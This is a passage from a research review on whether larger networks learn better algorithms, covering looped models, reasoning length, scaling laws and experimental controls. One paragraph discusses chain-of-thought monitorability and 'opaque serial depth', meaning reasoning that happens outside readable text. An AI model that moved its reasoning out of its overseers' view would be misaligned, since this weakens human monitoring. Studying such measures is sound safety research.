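If more loops don't raise accuracy, the network may not need them. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) requires, among other criteria, that accuracy on problems harder than those in training keeps rising as the network runs more loops than it did in training, and that the answer then stays stable. If accuracy is high but doesn't rise with more loops, the network has usually just seen enough similar problems. These criteria describe behaviour, so meeting them doesn't show which algorithm the network runs. Looping longer on harder inputs is not enough either, because, as the survey *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) notes, networks can learn to spend more loops on difficult words and still fail on longer texts.

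Looping can also let a network take more steps than its depth allows in one pass, for example when a task requires a chain of facts that each depend on the one before. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) found that networks trained with more loops generally learned longer chains without extra parameters, but the gain was uneven, and networks with seven and eight loops both reached 16 links. A larger network that is also deeper may follow longer chains simply because it runs more layers, so a fair test should let the smaller network loop until it has run as many.

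*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduces the Tiny Recursive Model, which starts from a draft answer and repeatedly runs a two-layer network to improve it. After training on 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles, with many shuffled copies of each, it solved 87.4% of 423,000 new ones. In its best setting, the model has only 5 million parameters but runs 42 layers per round, counting repeats, for 16 rounds, or 672 layers in all.

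The table compares it with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, an earlier looped network with 27 million parameters, at similar runtimes. Each row shows a separately trained pair of networks.

| Layers run per round (tiny / earlier model) | Tiny Recursive Model | Hierarchical Reasoning Model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 / 9 | 63.2% | 46.4% |
| 20 / 24 | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| 42 / 48 | 87.4% | 61.6% |
| 72 / 80 | 84.2% | 59.5% |
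| 84 / 96 | 85.8% | 58.8% |

The smaller network does better in every row, but the main reason is probably the training method. The earlier model adjusts its weights using only the last steps of each round. When Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the tiny model with that shortcut, its accuracy fell to 56.5%, close to the earlier model's 55.0%. In a cleaner comparison, Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled the tiny model's layers to four and halved the repetitions, which kept the runtime about the same. The extra parameters made the solution worse on new puzzles, lowering accuracy from 87.4% to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects overfitting to the small data set, but has no theory to back this up. Every puzzle was 9 × 9, so the study can't give an exponent.

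Experiments on looped language models are larger but provide less evidence about algorithms. Geiping and colleagues found in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) that extra loops at test time greatly improved a language model's reasoning. They trained only one model at scale, so they do not report how the exponent or the constant varies with model size.

*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) reports a different kind of exponent. In its formula for a language model's loss, running a block *r* times is equivalent to having *r*⁰·⁴⁶ separate blocks, so four loops are equivalent to about 1.9 blocks. A model with 410 million parameters that looped four times did about as well as an unlooped model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion. The exponent describes how loops substitute for parameters on ordinary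 text, not how many loops a problem of size *n* requires.

### Written reasoning

Language models can also use more runtime by writing out their reasoning before they answer. The number of tokens is easy to count, but it is an imperfect measure of computation, partly because each token takes more computation in a larger model. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) also points out that written reasoning lengthens the context a model has to process, while repeating layers does not.

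Estermann and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity*, tested four reasoning models on Tents, a puzzle in which the player places tents next to trees on a grid. A program can solve it in time proportional to the number of squares. On the puzzles that DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini solved, the number of tokens also grew roughly in proportion to the number of squares, which means an exponent close to 1 for both models. Their slopes were similar, but R1 always used more tokens. OpenAI has not published the size of o3-mini, and the models differ in many other ways, so the results don't isolate the effect of size.

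Fixed overhead can make an exponent look better than it is. Suppose one model uses 100 tokens per square, and another does the same after a 2,000-token introduction. Between 16 and 64 squares, the first model's token use rises from 1,600 to 6,400, which gives an exponent of 1. The second's rises from 3,600 to 8,400, which gives an exponent of about 0.6. The second model seems to have the better algorithm, but it uses just as many tokens per square, plus the introduction.

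A model can also use more tokens than it needs. Estermann and Wattenhofer ran o3-mini at three reasoning-effort settings, and the highest had the steepest slope. At that setting, the model solved bigger puzzles but spent more tokens on small ones that it could already solve at lower settings. The slope therefore changed even though the model's size did not. To find *T*∗(*n*), researchers would have to cut the reasoning off at different lengths and find the length at which accuracy reaches 90%.

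On harder problems, the token count may fall. None of the four models solved a Tents puzzle with more than 100 squares, and o3-mini's token use peaked at about that size. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found the same pattern in R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on several puzzles. Token use rose with difficulty up to a threshold that differed between models, then declined even though the models had plenty of room to continue. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a model solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, in stages. Its total token use dropped from about eight disks onwards, partly because a run ended if it failed at an early stage. A curve that includes failed attempts can therefore flatten because the model stops early, not because its algorithm is efficient.

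Comparisons within model families do find an effect of size. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that accuracy on a range of reasoning tasks peaks at a certain length of reasoning. According to *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025), the best length rises with difficulty, and larger models in the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families settle on shorter reasoning than smaller ones. This amounts to a lower constant factor when runtime is counted in tokens. But a model with ten times the parameters uses about ten times as much computation per token, so it would have to write less than about a tenth as many tokens to use less computation overall.

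Nobody has measured whether the exponent falls as well, but one theory suggests that it should not. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives a best reasoning length of (2/*d*′) ln *N*, where *N* depends on the task and *d*′ is the number of dimensions of the task that the model's internal states capture. A larger model has a higher *d*′. If *d*′ doubles, the best length halves for every *N*, so the larger model takes bigger steps, but the length of its reasoning grows with *N* in the same way. That would fit either a stronger network with the same general method or a model that has memorized some of the intermediate results and no longer has to write them down.

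### Answers in a single pass

When a model has to answer without writing out any reasoning, its runtime is fixed, so researchers can instead look for the biggest problem it can solve. If *T*∗(*n*) = *c* × *n*ᵏ, the size of that problem grows with runtime as *T* to the power 1/*k*. A network with twice as many layers could then solve problems twice as big if *k* is 1, but only about 1.4 times as big if *k* is 2.

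Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured this limit in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* for 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 sets of questions. They ranked the questions by how long people take to answer them, and separately by the fewest reasoning tokens o3-mini used in a correct answer, out of eight attempts. GPT-5.5 correctly answered half of the questions that take a person about three minutes, and half of those that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. The limit in human time has doubled about once a year since 2019.

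A model with a hundred layers that carried out one step per layer could not fit in 1,500 steps that each depend on the last. So either many of o3-mini's tokens are unnecessary, or GPT-5.5 does several steps at once, takes a shorter route or has memorized part of the answer. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test factual recall. They also have only one runtime for each model, and the models differ in depth, data and training as well as size, so we can't use the trend to estimate an exponent or a constant for the effect of size.

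OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reasoning without written steps improves as models get better at predicting text in pretraining, and with some architecture changes. To compare architectures, researchers need to know how many dependent steps each model can run between one written token and the next. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure based on the longest chain of computation that does not pass through readable text. The number of layers may no longer be a good estimate of this depth. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) cites a news report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. If so, it can run more steps in a single pass than it has separate layers.

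## Other explanations for a difference between sizes, and how to control for them

A small language model may fail where a large one succeeds because it never learned the task. This is the coverage explanation, and *Why Larger Models Learn More* makes the fullest case for it.

### Tasks that only larger networks learn

The argument starts from a formula that researchers often fit to the loss of language models:

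loss = *L*₀ + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *L*₀ is the loss that no model can avoid. With unlimited data the last term vanishes, but a small model still can't get below *L*₀ + *A*/*N*ᵅ. The paper puts α at about 0.46 and β at about 0.51. If developers divide their compute optimally between parameters and data, the data term is about 0.9 times the parameter term, so a model's loss above *L*₀ is about 1.9 times its parameter term. Since 4 to the power 0.46 is also about 1.9, a model trained this way with more than four times the parameters of a smaller one reaches a loss that the smaller one couldn't reach with any amount of data.

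The formula doesn't show where the smaller model's extra loss comes from. The model could miss some tasks entirely, or it could do every task slightly worse, as the precision account predicts. To examine each task separately, the researchers trained small networks on a mixture of up to 32 regression tasks. Each task's targets depend on several features of the input, some stronger than others, and a network of width *N* can pass on only *N* features across all tasks. The researchers proved that the best network keeps the features with the highest utility, which is a feature's strength multiplied by its task's frequency.

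Suppose a common task makes up 85% of the examples and a rare one 15%, and each has features of strength 1, 1/4 and 1/9. Multiplying frequency by strength gives utilities of 0.85, 0.21 and 0.09 for the common task and 0.15, 0.04 and 0.02 for the rare one. A network of width 2 uses both units for the common task, and only at width 3 does a network learn the rare task's first feature. Trained networks closely followed this ranking. Training ten times as long did not help the narrow networks learn the tasks they had missed.

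All these networks use the same method, so a larger one can do better here without a better algorithm. But the set-up doesn't fully separate coverage from precision, because a wider network also keeps more features of the common tasks and becomes more accurate at them.

The researchers also explain why a narrow network can't retain a rare task. Each example of a common task pulls the shared units back towards that task's features. In their simplest case, one unit serves two tasks, and each update on the common task removes a fixed fraction of what the unit had learned about the rare one. If that fraction is 2%, the unit keeps 82% after 10 updates and 13% after 100. A wide network soon learns the common tasks almost completely, so their updates become weak and the rare task's features survive until its next example. To test this, the researchers withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps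 at a time and then showed many examples of it at once, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each burst and lost it before the next, while wide networks kept more and built on it.

For a more realistic test, they used OLMo, an open family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained five sizes, from about 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, and inserted examples of two made-up tasks. Both tasks use 100 random tokens, each with a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model reads two tokens and must predict whether the first has the lower value. In the modular addition task, it must predict the token whose value is the sum of the two tokens' values modulo 100. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. They put half of the pairs in the training text and used the other half to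 test whether the model had learned the rule.

The frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the comparison task at much lower frequencies than smaller ones. On addition, only larger models trained at higher frequencies grokked and got new pairs right. Larger models also contained more of the features that the tasks require. For the comparison task, the feature was an ordering of the tokens along a single direction, and changing a token's position along it changed the answer as expected 96% of the time. For addition, the features were the circular representations that small networks use.

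Interference also fell with size. In the first feed-forward layer of the 20-million-parameter model, the updates from ordinary text often lined up with the direction that mattered for the comparison task, with an average cosine of 0.10. In the 1-billion-parameter model the average was below 0.0001, so the updates were almost at right angles to that direction. Some of the drop is due to geometry, since unrelated directions are closer to right angles when there are more dimensions.

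The most informative result comes from comparing models at the same loss on ordinary text. When the comparison task appeared 10 to 100 times per batch, models of all sizes had roughly the same loss on the task at a given loss on ordinary text. Larger models only learned faster. When the task appeared once per batch, the smaller models levelled off one after another while the larger ones kept improving. A tenfold increase in frequency thus removed most of the difference between sizes. The researchers suggest that adding examples of a task may be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the model.

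This is strong evidence for coverage on rare tasks. The addition result is more ambiguous, because the hypothesis that larger models learn better algorithms also predicts that they will find a general rule where smaller ones don't. To attribute the result to inductive bias, we would need a smaller model that fits the training pairs equally well but still fails on other pairs. The researchers measured how strongly each model represents the relevant features, but not whether small and large models that had both learned a task combine those features in the same way.

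### Skills as indivisible units

In an earlier theory, larger networks do better purely through coverage. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a network's abilities are made up of quanta, which are facts or skills that a network has either learned or not, and that networks learn the most frequently used quanta first. If the probability of needing the *k*th quantum is proportional to 1/*k*ᵅ⁺¹, and each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, then the avoidable loss is proportional to 1/*N*ᵅ, where *N* is the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters doubles the number of quanta learned, but the new ones are needed less often, so they reduce the loss by less. For the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083, at which doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 6%.

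"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tested its theory on a mixture of 500 parity problems, each depending on its own set of three bits. As networks grew, they learned individual problems abruptly and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

In this theory, a larger network never replaces a skill with a better version. The evidence for the theory is much weaker in language models than in the parity problems. For some tokens, the Pythia models' loss drops at one size, as it would if larger models had learned a single new skill. For most tokens, it drops at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that many skills contribute to each of those predictions, but a gradual gain in precision would produce the same pattern. They also acknowledge that scaling might completely change what networks learn instead of adding skills.

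In the OLMo experiments, models did worse on the comparison task when its examples came in bursts up to 100 batches apart, even though the total number of examples was the same. This suggests that capacity doesn't fully explain even differences in coverage, because the spacing of the examples shouldn't matter if a small model only lacked room for a rare task.

The simplest control for coverage is to train every network on a single task, as the small algorithmic experiments do. For language models, researchers can make a task more common in the training data until the small model learns it too, and then compare the circuits. If the circuits match, the original difference came from coverage.

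### Undertraining

A small network may also do worse because it hasn't trained long enough. *Retrieval Capabilities of Large Language Models Scale with Pretraining FLOPs* (2025) found that a model with 125 million parameters trained on 1.5 trillion tokens retrieved relevant documents as well as a model with about a billion parameters trained on 25.2 billion tokens. The small model used roughly six times as much training computation. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found that larger transformers reduced their loss earlier in training. It also cites a finding that many abilities appear in models of different sizes once their loss on general text falls below a certain threshold. That finding fits the OLMo results for frequent tasks but not for rare ones.

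Researchers can control for undertraining by comparing networks at the same training loss instead of after the same number of steps. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie et al., 2022) did this with language models trained on simplified data. Among models that had all reached the lowest possible loss, larger ones did better on other tasks. This is some of the most direct evidence that size affects inductive bias in language models. But training for longer after the loss reached its minimum and changing the training algorithm had similar effects, so a comparison of sizes has to hold both fixed. Flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly, best predicted performance, but a flatter solution need not be a different algorithm.

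*Nexus* (2026) shows that models with nearly equal loss can still perform differently on other tasks. The training method it introduces changed the loss on general text by less than 0.01 but improved performance on nearly all the other tasks tested. The improvement grew with model size, up to 2.3 billion parameters.

Comparing networks at the same loss can also mislead. A large network reaches the small one's final loss early in its own training, when it may still rely on stored answers. The modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied had fitted its training pairs thousands of passes before it generalized. Comparisons should therefore cover several levels of loss and continue until each network's behaviour on new inputs stops changing. In sorting, behaviour seems to settle fairly early. When Gatmiry and colleagues extended training from 60,000 to 100,000 steps, none of the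 775 networks switched between the single-stage and two-stage solutions. However, 16 lost the ability to sort, 14 of them at the narrowest width.

### Learning rates and starting weights

A learning rate that works well at one width can work badly at another. Suppose a unit adds up *n* inputs, each of size about 1 and multiplied by a weight. The starting weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and their total grows only as √*n*. Starting weights with a typical size of 1/√*n* therefore keep the total near 1 at every width. Training updates don't cancel, because they all push the total in the same direction. Adam, a common training rule, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. With a learning rate of 0.001, one step can therefore move the total by 0.1 when *n* is 100 and by 10 when *n* is 10,000. A rate that suits the narrow network can make the wide one unstable,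 and a rate low enough for the wide network makes the narrow one learn slowly.

The best learning rate can change with a network's width. Maximal update parametrization, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021, is a set of rules that corrects for this. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains that, for hidden layers of width *n*, the rules make the variance of the starting weights proportional to 1/*n* and divide the learning rate by *n*. Researchers can then find the best learning rate on a narrow network and use the rescaled rate on a wide one. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that this works across widths for deep networks without nonlinear functions. In that proof, the rules also make the last layer's starting weights smaller than usual.

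Rescaling a network's weights and learning rates can affect which algorithm it learns, as well as how fast it learns. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) explains that this rescaling was a response to the "lazy" regime, in which a very wide network's internal features barely change during training. A lazy network can only combine the random features it started with. If a study doesn't rescale the weights and learning rates, its wide networks may learn a different kind of solution because they are closer to this regime, rather than because they have more parameters.

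In the sorting experiments, a slightly larger spread of starting weights in one layer was enough to determine which solution every network learned. When Gatmiry and colleagues changed the spread in both layers together, networks tended to learn the two-stage solution at some intermediate values and the single-stage one at others, with no clear pattern. A comparison of widths could therefore give a different result with a different spread of starting weights.

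The OLMo experiments may also have put the smaller models at a disadvantage. Models of every width, from 64 to 4,096, had the same initial learning rate, 0.0003. If the best rate is inversely proportional to width, it is 64 times higher for the narrowest model than for the widest. The smallest models may therefore have trained too slowly, although the narrow networks in the regression experiments gained nothing from much longer training.

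*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that maximal update parametrization works mainly early in training unless researchers also adjust the weight decay. Depth is harder to correct for. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) cites a result in which the right learning rate is proportional to the number of layers to the power −3/2, so a network with four times the layers needs one-eighth of the rate. But *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about whether settings carry over between depths.

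A safer control, though it takes more compute, is to search for the best learning rate separately at each size. Researchers should choose the rate by training loss, because choosing it by accuracy on longer problems would select for the algorithm whose frequency they want to measure.

### Width and depth

Two networks with the same number of parameters can behave very differently if one is wide and the other deep. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained transformers to count from one number to another in up to 30 steps and tested them on 60. One-layer networks failed this test at every width, though they were nearly perfect at the training lengths. Adding layers generally helped, but widening four-layer networks first made them less likely to succeed on longer counts, then more likely.

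Their experiment on English grammar is closer to a test of the hypothesis. Transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules. One moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main auxiliary. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only the second rule gives a grammatical question. On sentences like this, three-layer networks typically scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and some scored 0%.

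Precision alone can't explain this, because making a procedure that is right 70% of the time more precise wouldn't make it wrong every time. The deeper networks had learned to follow a rule consistently, but a few had learned the wrong one. Zhao and colleagues think the three-layer networks lacked the capacity for either rule. If so, the result shows more about what extra layers make possible than about which solution training tends to find.

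Researchers should therefore vary width and depth separately, and let shallow networks loop so that they run as many layers as deep ones.

### Averaging and rounding

A larger network may run several copies of the same procedure and average their results. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) argue that language models use most of their layers in roughly this way. In Pythia-410M, the middle layers each changed the model's internal state by a similar small amount for 99.6% of tokens. In deeper models, each layer made a smaller change. Successive changes were only weakly related, whereas in a smooth step-by-step calculation they should be closely related. When Liu and colleagues fitted a formula with separate terms for width and depth to about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, the depth term was roughly proportional to 1/depth.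 Averaging independent errors would produce this pattern, but so would some kinds of smooth calculation. They ruled those out mainly by comparison with small artificial networks.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, averaged the predictions of separately trained models of the same size and compared the resulting loss with that of the individual models. In the DataDecide family, the loss that averaging removed was proportional to *N* to the power −0.162, where *N* is model size, and the avoidable loss that remained was proportional to *N* to the power −0.240. A tenfold increase in size therefore cuts the first by about 31% and the second by about 42%. The second figure depends on an estimate of the unavoidable loss, but the remaining avoidable loss also fell faster with size in the other families.

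Larger models thus reduce both the differences between runs and the errors that small models have in common. Those common errors could come from a worse algorithm or from tasks that none of the small models learned.

The corresponding control compares one large network with a pool of small ones that have the same total number of parameters. If the pool does as well, averaging is enough to explain the difference. If the small networks share a flawed algorithm, pooling won't help. For example, ten networks that look back only three columns for a carry would all get 9,999 + 1 wrong, and so would their average. The small networks need to train separately from the start, because Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that models disagree less the longer they share their early training.

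Rounding can produce similar differences. Suppose a network adds modulo 113 using a single circle, with *k* = 1. It gives the correct answer a score of 1 and the neighbouring answers about 0.9985. Many AI chips use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so both scores round to 1 and the answers tie. A larger network with more circles would still get the sum right, although both use the same method. Researchers can rerun both networks with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers to see whether the gap closes.

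### Memorized test items and released models

Larger language models memorize more of their training text, so they gain more when test questions appear in it. The made-up tasks in the OLMo experiments avoid this problem, since nobody had written about the hidden values of those tokens. For tests on ordinary text, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used web pages collected in August 2026 to reduce overlap with the models' training data.

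Even a made-up task needs a careful split between training and test items. If the task is addition, a random split of ordered pairs into halves puts the mirror image of about half the test pairs in the training data, because *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*. A network that memorized its training sums and ignored the order of the inputs would then score about 50% on the test without having learned to add. Putting both orders of each pair in the same half prevents this.

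Commercial models of different sizes usually differ in other ways, including their training data. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues point out that most open families don't cover enough combinations of width and depth to separate their effects, and that combining families introduces differences in design and training. Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi are more suitable families because they include models that differ only in seed. Even a purpose-built comparison can have small unintended differences. For example, the smallest OLMo model had 8 layers and the others had 16, so the step from the smallest model to the next changed depth as well as width.

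Training comparable models from scratch solves this problem, but it is expensive. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compared designs this way in 64 runs at 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, all on the same data and with tuned learning rates. Several differences between designs were clear in these runs but almost invisible in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, so a small experiment may miss a real difference. However, results on artificial tasks designed to expose particular weaknesses had predicted several of these differences using models about 80 times smaller.

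### How many seeds a comparison needs

If only some networks of a given size learn an algorithm, researchers need to compare the share that learn it at each size. When the true share is *p* and researchers train *n* networks, the standard error of the measured share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The table uses *p* = 0.26, the share of sorting networks that learned the two-stage solution.

| Seeds | Standard error of the share | Chance that no run finds the algorithm |
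|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 points | 74% |
| 5 | 20 points | 22% |
| 20 | 10 points | 0.2% |
| 100 | 4 points | Practically zero |

If networks of a given size learn the two-stage solution in 26% of runs, a researcher who trains five seeds has a 22% chance of never seeing it, and could wrongly conclude that networks of this size never learn it. Comparing two sizes takes more runs. If a larger network learns the solution in 50% of runs, the difference is 24 points, but its standard error is about 30 points with five seeds per size and about 7 points with 100. Detecting a smaller rise, such as from 26% to 36%, takes about 330 runs per size for an 80% chance of statistical significance at the 5% level.

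Zhao and colleagues trained networks on addition and counting, with 200 to 250 seeds per size. At many sizes, some networks did well on longer problems and others did badly, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful runs changed gradually. Someone who had trained only one network per size could have seen a sudden jump or a smooth improvement, depending on the seeds. Reusing a seed across sizes doesn't help, because it produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes.

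Averaging over runs can also mislead. In the counting experiment, average accuracy on longer counts fell and then rose with width because the share of successful runs did the same. Among the successful runs, accuracy rose throughout. It is therefore better to report, for each algorithm, the share of runs that learn it and the accuracy of those runs.

Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the last attention layer and output layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with random weights and retrained them, using 80 seeds. In one comparison, 10% of the new training data came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Some of the networks with 0.5 billion parameters scored almost nothing, and the rest scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The networks with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around 25% or higher.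 When exam questions made up more than 20% of the data, all the smaller networks also scored around 25% or higher. As in the OLMo experiments, more examples of the task had much the same effect as more parameters.

The retrained networks shared nearly all their original training, so this method probably understates how much full runs would vary. The variation also can't be detected from the training loss, because the losses for the 80 seeds formed a single smooth cluster.

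### An experiment to separate the explanations

Sorting is a good task for a direct test because networks learn at least two algorithms for it, and switching off one attention layer usually shows which one a network uses. The test would address the correctness hypothesis, that larger networks more often learn an algorithm that works on longer lists.

Researchers could train two-layer networks at widths of 32, 64, 128 and 256, plus four-layer and eight-layer networks at width 64. They would train each of these six networks with 100 seeds at each of three training lengths, such as 20,000, 60,000 and 180,000 steps, for a total of 1,800 runs. Each length needs its own runs because the learning rate normally falls towards the end of training, so a snapshot from the middle of a long run isn't a finished network. Doing every run both with and without maximal update parametrization would double the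 total to 3,600, which is feasible because the networks are tiny. All of them should have one attention head per layer at first, because two-layer networks with two heads succeeded on longer lists whichever solution they learned.

The researchers would compare networks that have reached the same training loss on lists of 16 numbers, and repeat the comparison at several levels of loss. They should also report how many runs never reach each level. If they dropped those runs and small networks failed more often, the remaining small networks would be an unrepresentative sample. For every network, they would switch off the attention layers one at a time and test performance on lists of consecutive numbers and on longer random lists.

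Two smaller sets of runs would create conditions in which storage and coverage could affect the results. In one, the network is trained on only a fixed set of 10,000 lists, which it could memorize. In the other, sorting makes up one in a thousand training examples and the rest come from other tasks.

| Explanation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Better algorithm | At equal training loss, a larger share of the bigger networks can sort consecutive numbers and longer lists, with either way of scaling the weights |
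| Precision | All sizes learn each algorithm equally often; bigger networks make fewer errors with the same algorithm, and pooling small networks closes much of the gap |
| Storage | With the fixed set, bigger networks do better on lists similar to the training lists, but not on consecutive numbers |
| Coverage | Sizes differ only when sorting is rare among other tasks, and making it more frequent removes the difference |
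| Undertraining or poor tuning | The difference shrinks with longer training or disappears when the weights and learning rates are rescaled |

To test for efficiency instead of correctness, researchers could use looped networks on a similar grid and compare how the runtime the networks need grows with the length of the list.

Existing results suggest that extra width will make the two-stage solution rarer and extra depth will make it more common. If width still has this effect after the rescaling, it changes the inductive bias, but in the opposite direction from the hypothesis. The researchers could then repeat the grid on the task of finding the smallest number in a list, to see whether width also favours the single-stage solution when that solution works better on longer lists.
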